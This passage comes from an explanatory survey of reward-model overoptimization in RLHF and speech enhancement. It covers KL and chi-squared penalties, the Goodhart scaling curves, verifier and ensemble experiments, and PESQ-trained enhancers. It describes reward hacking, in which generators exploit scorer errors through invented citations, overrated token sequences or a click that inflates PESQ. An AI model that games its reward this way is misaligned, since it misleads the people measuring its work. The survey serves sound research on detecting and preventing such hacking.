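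DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the generator on the labelled pairs without a separate scorer, and WPO adds weights based only on the current generator's probabilities. RLP-SPG refits the scorer on new outputs, using synthetic labels that favour answers agreeing with most of the other samples. The first column averages three runs, and the others report one run each. The gains are large for summaries, but on AlpacaFarm they are only one or two points over the best baseline, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold scorer as both labeller and judge for summaries, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three stages of OCRM.

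Importance weighting probably did not produce most of this improvement. The language experiments set η to 0.001 and divided by a mixture that was 90% original generator and 10% current one. Under the paper's formula, no weight can then exceed 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. The refitted scorers therefore learned from nearly unweighted data. Values of η up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% in single runs, with no clear trend.

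The ablations support the same conclusion. In one run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original scorer raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The reported ablations do not include a natural control, a scorer refitted with every weight set to 1.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the doubt. This follow-up used the same summarization task, again with a gold scorer as labeller and judge, and moved the reference point at intervals without reweighting anything. Pythia 1B went from 62.2% to 78.1%, but Qwen 1.5B did not improve.

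The clearest evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in the original OCRM paper. The outputs were points in a plane, the scorer was a network with only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. With the original scorer, true reward rose and then fell, but reweighted scorers brought the generator close to the optimum in three rounds. The theory is most persuasive in this kind of setting, where the scorer is very limited and data is plentiful.

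Importance weights may also matter less for large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades with more passes over the data if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Some forms of regularization restored part of the effect.

Exact weights also require the original generator's probability for every answer in the scorer's training set. Developers have these probabilities if they sampled the answers from a model they still have access to, but usually not if the dataset mixes many models' outputs with human writing, as OpenAI's summarization comparisons did.

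### Outputs the starting generator never wrote

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the denominator of the weight is never zero, and with unlimited data the correction would be exact. A finite dataset, however, can lack the kinds of answer that need correcting. Suppose the generator has learned to put an invented citation in 1% of its answers, and the original did so once in a billion answers. The OCRM dataset contains about 557,000 answers, so the expected number with an invented citation is 0.0006. An answer with an invented citation would get a weight of ten million, but the dataset has none to apply it to. The scorer's ratings of invented citations are therefore extrapolated from other answers, and reweighting those answers adds no information about invented citations.

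Developers may not notice the gap. The usual check on importance weighting is to estimate its variance from the same sample, which Chatterjee and Diaconis call inherently unreliable. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the results of reinforcement learning from existing generators, has a similar weakness. It combines the changes in probability that those generators learned, and its accuracy depends on how closely such a combination can match the new reward. It measures this match, called coverage, on a set of calibration answers, so a rare exploit missing from that set can cause most of the error without changing the measured coverage.

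Unlabelled outputs from the current generator could supply some of the missing information. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) fits a scorer to labelled data from one domain and uses unlabelled data from another to make the scorer's internal features similar across the two. The paper tests this mainly on changes of language and style. When the scorer was trained on Reddit users' preferences between human-written answers in English and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, the method raised average accuracy on held-out preferences from 62.1% to 66.1%. The method can teach a scorer to recognise a quality it already rewards when that quality appears in a different form. Developers still need new labels to find out whether people like something that no labelled example contains.

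### What the KL penalty guarantees

The KL penalty keeps the generator close to the kind of outputs the scorer was trained on. But it limits only an average over outputs, so even when that average is small, the generator can still produce rare outputs on which the scorer is badly wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation for a generator that behaves as before except that it produces some output a fraction α of the time. If the original produced that output with a much smaller probability q, the divergence is about α · log(α/q). For the invented citations this is 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16, a quarter of the divergence of best-of-4 sampling. With β = 0.05, the penalty lowers the average score by 0.008. If the scorer overrates these answers by 10 points, they raise the average by 0.1, so inventing citations still increases the reward after the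 penalty.

In general, the generator benefits from the habit if the scorer overrates it by more than β · log(α/q), which is 0.8 points here. Rarity affects this threshold only through the logarithm, so making the habit a thousand times rarer at the start raises the threshold by just 0.35 points.

The penalty is much better at stopping gibberish than at stopping fluent bad habits that were merely uncommon at the start, so those habits are the greater danger. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would overrate. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average for ordinary answers, and the logarithm of its original probability was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

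How much protection a small divergence from the original generator gives depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme overratings become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some generators score arbitrarily high with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet are no better than the original. Training may not find such a generator. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty on divergence raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues sampled two reward models, which looked light-tailed apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They add that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

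Other penalties respond more strongly to outputs that were rare under the original generator. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by averaging π/π₀ over the current generator's answers, without taking the logarithm as KL divergence does. Subtracting 1 from this average gives the chi-squared divergence. For the invented citations, the average is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000, while the KL divergence is 0.16. The scorer's average absolute error on the current generator's answers is at most the square root of the product of this average and the scorer's mean squared error on the original generator's answers. Limiting the KL divergence gives a comparable guarantee only with a further assumption about extreme errors, such as light tails.

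*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a chi-squared divergence penalty to prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, assuming that score and true reward correlate on the original generator's outputs. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, this penalty often achieved higher true reward than a KL penalty, and the results depended less on its exact strength. However, it penalizes a rare good answer as heavily as a rare bad one, because the original data is not enough to distinguish them.

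The generator's distance from its starting point is also an imperfect guide to the scorer's accuracy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used gold labels to track their scorer's loss on the current generator's summaries. Within each stage, the loss fell as training continued after the score had levelled off. They attribute this to the generator settling in regions where small changes to its weights barely alter the score. A high score is more likely to be wrong where near-identical answers get very different scores.

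An alternative to the KL penalty is a penalty on the size of the score's gradient with respect to the generator's weights. In a test on AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the starting generator's outputs and judged the final ones. A Qwen generator with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty and 52.8% when trained with the KL penalty. The gradient penalty would offer no protection if the scorer were wrong by the same amount across a whole region, because such an error creates no sharp peak to avoid.

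## How optimization finds the scorer's errors

A scorer's errors can mislead developers even if the generator never changes. Suppose developers sample many outputs from the generator that supplied the scorer's training data and keep the one with the highest score. That output usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrates it. Corrections for distribution shift, such as importance weighting, don't help here because the outputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

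### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Let an output's score be its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest score among 100 independent outputs is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so the highest-scoring output has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77, even though errors average zero across all outputs.

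The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, but the winner is still better on average than a random output, which has an expected quality of 0. A perfect scorer would have reached 2.51. More samples raise both the score and the quality. With 10,000, the expected score is 5.45 and the expected quality is 2.72.

Gao and colleagues' general rule is that, with independent normal errors, the expected quality at a given score is (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). A noisier scorer makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so this kind of noise cannot make quality fall as the score rises. Quality did fall in their experiments, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

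### Errors that make quality stall or fall

The errors may be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider developers who keep only outputs that score above some threshold. They prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the generator's ordinary average as the threshold rises. For example, suppose quality is normal as before, but the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Quality alone exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ outputs, while the error alone exceeds 10 once in a thousand. Nearly every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error, and the average quality of these outputs is only about 0.3. For outputs that score above 100, it is about 0.03.

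Light-tailed errors can also do damage if they are larger on bad outputs. Suppose 99% of outputs behave as in the first example, and the other 1% are fluent nonsense with a quality of −3. The scorer is less accurate on the nonsense, where its errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. In both groups, the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

| Score | Outputs that score at least this | Nonsense among outputs with this score | Their average quality |
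|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 59 | 0.6% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1 in 410 | 1.7% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 6.6% | 2.14 |
| 6 | 1 in 41,000 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1 in 215,000 | 79% | −1.66 |
| 8 | 1 in 810,000 | 98% | −2.87 |

Moderate selection improves quality, and strong selection finds almost nothing but nonsense.

Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, because the public reward models Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed. They concede that OpenAI's scorers may have had heavier tails.

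### Verifiers for a model's own maths solutions

An early experiment at OpenAI found such a decline without changing the generator. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 grade-school problems from GSM8K, a dataset they had built. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned generator and marked each one correct if its final answer matched the known answer. They trained a scorer, which they called a verifier, to predict these marks. To test it, they had the generator write many solutions to each of 1,000 unseen problems, had the verifier pick one solution per problem, and checked the final answers of those it picked.

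Having the verifier pick from 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With 6-billion-parameter models, results improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Fitting error is the remaining explanation. The generator never trained against the verifier, so a changing generator cannot be the cause. Labelling error is also ruled out because the training labels and the final test both counted flawed reasoning as correct when it happened to reach the right answer. The researchers got better results from the verifier by having several of its top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. This plausibly works because a solution that the verifier ranks highly by mistake is unlikely to share its wrong answer with the others.

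They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that verifiers often use coarse cues to tell a particular generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, a verifier could be useful for that generator but unreliable for others.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In their gold-scorer experiment, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall closely enough to fit formulas to it. Most runs used a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, which answered a broad range of instructions. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, they found that the gold score R follows

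best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly further optimization erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, it would peak at d = 2, or about 147 samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual.

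The first worked example helps explain why d is the natural variable. The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1. With independent normal errors, quality therefore rises roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that independent noise makes α smaller than the slope of the scorer's own score, and that β mostly reflects scorers failing on outputs unlike their training data. The straight-line scorer in the quadratic example failed in this way.

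The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and then found that it predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the small scorer's own score, which developers would normally see during training without seeing the gold score.

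Results for single prompts are much less regular than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that the small scorer rated highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the small scorer and 0.48 from the gold scorer. The highest-rated out of 1,000 was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 from the small scorer and −0.34 from the gold scorer. The highest-rated out of 30,000 described a pothole, and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold scorer wrongly rated the pothole answer above "A sponge", the correct one, so the experiment counts the change as an improvement.

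Larger scorers tolerated more optimization. Their coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and in reinforcement learning only β had to change with scorer size. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Scorers of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that more data helped. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the scorers, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one.

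A generator with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across the two methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small scorer, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

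Later work has broadly confirmed the shape of the curves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it qualitatively with open models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends it to methods such as DPO, which train no separate scorer. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence when GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so these data do not establish the logarithmic form.

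The main addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimization as choosing among outputs whose qualities are independent normal variables, using M noisy comparisons and a KL budget K. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

Once the budget K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no gain without more data, and developers risk overoptimization. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

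The experiments used answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 70-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled pairs of these answers and measured the results. With noiseless labels and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak gain closely fitted the predicted form (R² of 0.97 to 0.99), though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed generator, so it is still unknown whether the law holds when the generator itself is trained.

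### Test accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Developers usually check a scorer by counting how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. In the first worked example, the scorer ranks 75.0% of random pairs correctly. Adding the nonsense outputs raises its accuracy to 75.1%, because they usually score low and are easy to rank. The scorer that fails under strong selection would therefore do slightly better on this test, which uses typical outputs rather than the extreme ones that optimization finds.

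Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same problem in real scorers. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 scorers per task and size. For summaries and assistant dialogue, the scorers learned from people's choices between outputs that mostly came from other models. The scorers' test accuracies were nearly identical. Mid-sized summary scorers, for example, averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two scorers from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one scorer widened the disagreements.

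Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Reinforcement learning learns from differences between scores, so it is slow if a scorer ranks the generator's likely outputs correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. All else equal, a thousandfold lower variance requires at least ten times as long.

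They tested the idea on a Pythia generator with 2.8 billion parameters. Five scorers learned from different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and outputs by other models from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold scorer, supplying all the labels and the final measure of quality. A sixth scorer was the gold scorer with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. All scores were on a common scale:

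| Scorer | Variance on generator's outputs | Accuracy on generator's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scorer | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold scorer improved the generator more slowly than less accurate scorers did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of scorers, one of them built to be an exception, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

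The scorer trained only on other models' outputs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the outputs it would have to score. Razin and colleagues report that scorers with this profile worked poorly as rewards and tended to cause reward hacking. High variance in a scorer's scores helps mainly by speeding up training, and true reward can still level off or fall later if the scorer is inaccurate. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always best for that method.

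Some scorer errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified generator and shows that training can stall on mediocre outputs that are already common. A scorer that wrongly rates those outputs low can steer the generator past them. Errors on very rare outputs are harmless in this analysis, but the probability below which an output counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. Accuracy measures that weight errors by their expected harm usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, though often still weakly.

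*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 scorers and reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-n results. In reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the scorer and generator came from the same model family. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a scorer on verified outputs from the generator improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. A benchmark may well separate strong scorers from weak ones across a wide field and still give a higher score to the wrong one for a particular generator.

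### Combining several scorers

If scorers with similar test accuracy make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. In the best-of-100 example, a single scorer picks a winner with an expected quality of 1.77. Averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the winner's expected quality to 2.29. If the five share half their error variance, averaging cuts it only to 0.6, and the expected quality is 1.98. Averaging an unlimited number of such scorers would raise it only to 2.05.

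Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five scorers trained on a 1.4-billion-parameter generator's own outputs. A 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled the outputs and measured final quality. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved final quality over single scorers by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization, but plain averaging did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single scorer required a penalty 20 times as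 large, which reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preference labels and judged the results with a larger scorer trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a separate language model. Ensembles beat single scorers, and ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Each Bradley-Terry scorer can add its own constant to all of a prompt's scores, which would make the lowest or median score across the ensemble meaningless, so they trained each scorer to give the two responses in a pair scores that sum to nearly zero.

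Some errors remained in every ensemble. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. If people in the training data tend to prefer longer summaries, every scorer fitted to that data can learn to reward length, whatever its random seed.

Penalizing disagreement between scorers does not help against an error they share, because their scores agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. Errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt are harmless, but a model can still exploit errors that vary from answer to answer, even after the scores are averaged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased scorers reduce reward hacking, but cautions that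 scorers fine-tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors.

Using different models as judges may not stop the generator from exploiting scoring errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models graded a generator's maths solutions, and the generator trained on their combined verdict. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with extended training it fell while the group's reward kept rising.

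## Speech enhancement, where correct labels cost nothing

A speech enhancer is a network that takes a noisy recording and returns a cleaner one. Developers often measure the quality of its output with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a formula that the International Telecommunication Union standardized in 2001 for telephone systems. PESQ compares the output with a clean recording of the same speech. It aligns the two in time and loudness, transforms both to approximate human hearing, adds up the differences, and converts the total into an estimate of the rating listeners would give, up to about 4.5.

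Developers usually make their training data by adding noise to clean speech, so they have the clean version and can compute PESQ for any output. The labels take only computing time to produce, and the same output always gets the same label. Researchers can therefore measure a scorer's error in predicting PESQ (fitting error) separately from PESQ's disagreement with listeners (labelling error).

Developers need a scorer here because PESQ is not fully differentiable, so it cannot supply the gradient needed to train an enhancer. Reinforcement learning can use the real PESQ scores directly, but it tends to be slow. A neural network that imitates PESQ can supply the gradient.

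### A frozen imitation of PESQ

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) built such an imitation, called Quality-Net, in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*. They mixed 300 clean sentences with ten types of noise at five levels to make 15,000 noisy recordings. Quality-Net learned to predict PESQ for these recordings and for an enhancer's outputs. They then froze Quality-Net and used it to fine-tune an enhancer of the same design that had already learned to reproduce clean speech.

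Average PESQ on the test recordings rose from 2.47 to 2.57, and 15 listeners significantly preferred the fine-tuned enhancer to one trained only to reproduce clean speech. However, following Quality-Net's gradient improved real PESQ only for the first few updates. After that, real PESQ fell while predicted PESQ kept rising. The researchers attribute this to Quality-Net never having seen speech from the updated enhancer. PESQ supplied both the labels and the final measure, so the decline was entirely due to Quality-Net's error in fitting PESQ.

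### Relabelling the outputs every round

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) updated the scorer and the enhancer in turn. Its structure comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network learns to tell real examples, labelled 1, from generated ones, labelled 0. MetricGAN instead labels each enhanced recording with its PESQ score, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible.

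Let x be a noisy recording, c the clean version and G(x) the enhancer's output. D is the scorer's prediction and Q is the rescaled PESQ. Averaged over recordings, the two losses are

scorer: (D(c, c) − 1)² + (D(G(x), c) − Q(G(x), c))²

enhancer: (D(G(x), c) − 1)²

The first term of the scorer's loss trains it to score clean speech as 1, and the second trains it to predict the true score of the enhancer's current output.

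Suppose at the start of a round, the scorer predicts 0.75 for an enhanced recording whose rescaled PESQ is 0.60. The error adds 0.0225 to the scorer's loss. The developers update the scorer while holding the enhancer fixed, and its prediction falls to 0.61. They then hold the scorer fixed and pass its gradient back into the enhancer, whose loss on this recording is (0.61 − 1)², or about 0.15. After the enhancer's update, the scorer might predict 0.66 for the new output when the true score is 0.63. The developers start the next round by computing that true score and correcting the scorer's new error. This is like refitting the straight line in the 4x − x² example, with a neural network in place of the line.

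On a test set with mild to severe noise, an enhancer trained only to match a target computed from the clean speech averaged a PESQ of 2.03. Adding an ordinary GAN loss gave 2.00, reinforcement learning on real PESQ scores gave 2.10, and MetricGAN gave 2.13. Fifteen listeners significantly preferred MetricGAN's output to that of the first two enhancers.

Training against a frozen scorer sometimes produced as high a final score as relabelling, provided it stopped in time. At the four noise levels that both papers tested, the Quality-Net and MetricGAN enhancers each averaged 2.37. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, a widely used set of noisy recordings, MetricGAN reached 2.86 and the Quality-Net enhancer 2.71. MetricGAN's more consistent advantage was that it could train an enhancer from scratch, whereas Quality-Net was useful only for a few updates to an enhancer that already worked.

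### Labels from a wider range of outputs

The enhancer is trained using the scorer's gradient, but the labels specify only the scorer's values at particular outputs. Kawanaka, Koizumi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stable Training of DNN for Speech Enhancement based on Perceptually-Motivated Black-Box Cost* that labels for clean speech and current outputs leave the scorer's predictions for noisier speech almost unconstrained. They added the unprocessed noisy recordings as a third set of examples. With this and other changes, PESQ rose steadily in all three of their trial runs. They also note that PESQ is slow to compute, which limited how many recordings they could label per update.

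Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *MetricGAN+*, adopted the third term and also studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a scorer that learns only from current outputs can lose accuracy on earlier ones. They stored old outputs with their PESQ scores and replayed some of them in each round. Without replay, PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND reached 2.82. Replaying 10% of the stored outputs raised it to 3.02, and 20% raised it to 3.05. A more flexible output layer in the enhancer then raised it to 3.15.

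Close, Hain and Goetze (2022), in *MetricGAN+/-*, added a second generator trained to reach a chosen score below the maximum, so that the scorer trains on outputs of more varied quality. PESQ rose from 3.05 in their rerun of MetricGAN+ to 3.22. Most of the gain seems to have come from more labelled outputs, since doubling the replay share without a second generator gave 3.17, and training the second generator for the top score, like the first, gave 3.20. On real recordings from a different dataset, the full method scored 1.76 and MetricGAN+ scored 1.54.

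Fresh labels from one dataset may not make the scorer accurate on another. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested a scorer trained with MetricGAN's two-term loss alongside SEMamba, a recent enhancer. On enhanced speech from VoiceBank-DEMAND, the training dataset, the scorer predicted an average PESQ of 3.34, and the real average was 3.42. On enhanced speech from EARS-WHAM, a harder dataset it wasn't trained on, it predicted 1.75 when the real average was 2.16. Its predictions were also too high for VoiceBank-DEMAND's unprocessed noisy recordings, averaging 2.45 when real PESQ was 1.97, which fits Kawanaka's argument for including such recordings in training.

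### Where PESQ and listeners disagree

A perfect imitation of PESQ would still reproduce any mistakes in the formula. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) tested how serious those mistakes are in *The PESQetarian*, using a hand-written, differentiable version of PESQ instead of a learned imitation. They trained the same network on VoiceBank-DEMAND with different losses, including one that minimized squared error against the clean speech and one that only maximized PESQ. The "PESQetarian" is the enhancer trained only to maximize PESQ.

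| Measure (higher is better) | Noisy input | Squared error | PESQetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |

POLQA is the formula that replaced PESQ as the official standard, and DNSMOS is a network that predicts human ratings. Ten audio experts, who each rated ten samples, gave the squared-error enhancer the best ratings of the trained models and the PESQetarian the worst, below even the noisy input. The PESQetarian added high-pitched artefacts that PESQ barely penalized.

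Another network, trained to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible, learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. The trick also works without a network. Setting the first sample of each noisy file to 666 raised average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024. PESQ matches loudness using each recording's total power, and the click inflates that power so much that the formula badly underestimates the remaining differences. PESQ doesn't count the click itself as distortion because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero. A more robust loudness estimate fixed this in the differentiable version of PESQ, but the PESQetarian had exploited other weaknesses.

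In a further experiment, the researchers directly adjusted the audio samples of six recordings to maximize the differentiable version of PESQ. The average score on this version rose from 1.89 to 4.40, while real PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76. The difference between 4.40 and 3.76 is fitting error. POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and the recordings sounded worse than expected from their PESQ scores, which points to labelling error as well.

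Developers rarely train on PESQ alone, so de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues tested giving it less weight in their 2026 study. They compared three versions of a diffusion-based enhancer that differed in how much weight differentiable PESQ had in the training loss. Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of outputs without knowing which model had made them and chose the better one.

| Measure | No PESQ loss | Moderate weight | High weight |
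|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ, familiar data | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| PESQ, unfamiliar data | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| POLQA, familiar data | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| Listener preference | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.095 |

The last row gives Bradley-Terry strengths, which imply that listeners would choose the version without a PESQ loss over the moderate one 59% of the time and over the high one 85% of the time. On familiar data, listeners rated the version without the loss and the moderate one about equally, although their PESQ scores differed by 0.65.

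The experts also compared SEMamba with and without its MetricGAN-style loss, which is meant to raise PESQ. The loss raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar data, where the scorer was inaccurate. Overall, they preferred the version without the loss (p = 0.03), and they did not favor the version with it even on familiar data.

Papers on PESQ training often also report three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, as supporting evidence. These scores are poor independent checks because they combine PESQ with other formulas. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance, respectively.

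These results seem to contradict the early listening tests, in which people preferred enhancers trained on imitations of PESQ. One likely reason is that the early enhancers could only turn sounds down, not add new ones, because they multiplied each part of the noisy recording's spectrum by a number between 0 and 1. The PESQetarian could output any spectrum. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing*, noticed that training on PESQ could add high-frequency noise, which PESQ does not detect, so they recommended enhancers that only turn sounds down. The early enhancers also started from lower quality, where raising a flawed score may still improve the sound.

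### Scorers of human opinion

PESQ also needs a clean reference, which does not exist for most real recordings. Developers who want to train on such recordings, or to avoid PESQ's mistakes, can use scorers that predict listeners' ratings directly. This can reduce labelling error, but new labels then have to come from people. *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2024) reports a small listening test in which ratings of overall quality on a five-point scale had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it takes 256 ratings to estimate one recording's average rating with a standard error of 0.05. MetricGAN+ labels 100 new outputs per round, so matching that precision for each would take 25,600 ratings per round. A scorer can learn from much noisier labels, because their errors partly cancel across recordings,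 but it would still need new ratings every round.

Developers therefore usually freeze the scorer, which brings back Quality-Net's problem. In the same paper, Close and colleagues trained a scorer on public collections of human ratings, not on their enhancer's outputs, and then used it as a frozen loss. When the scorer was the only loss, its average score for the enhanced speech rose to 0.88, higher than the 0.67 it gave clean speech. But the outputs were mostly meaningless sound, and their PESQ was 1.43, worse than the noisy input's 1.97. Giving a conventional loss 10% of the weight raised PESQ to 2.37, though the enhancers still added a speech-like noise to the start of recordings. In a test with 16 listeners, the enhancer trained without the scorer got the highest overall ratings.

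Relabelling with a learned scorer does not solve this. For the CHiME-7 challenge, a team used a MetricGAN-style method to train an imitation of DNSMOS, a scorer trained on people's ratings of noisy clips. Each round corrected the imitation's errors in predicting DNSMOS scores, but DNSMOS stayed frozen. Close and colleagues report that this entry had the best DNSMOS scores and the lowest ratings from listeners among the entries that reached the listening test. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*, Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024) found that several learned scorers correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings in that challenge, and that traditional formulas that use a clean reference were more reliable.

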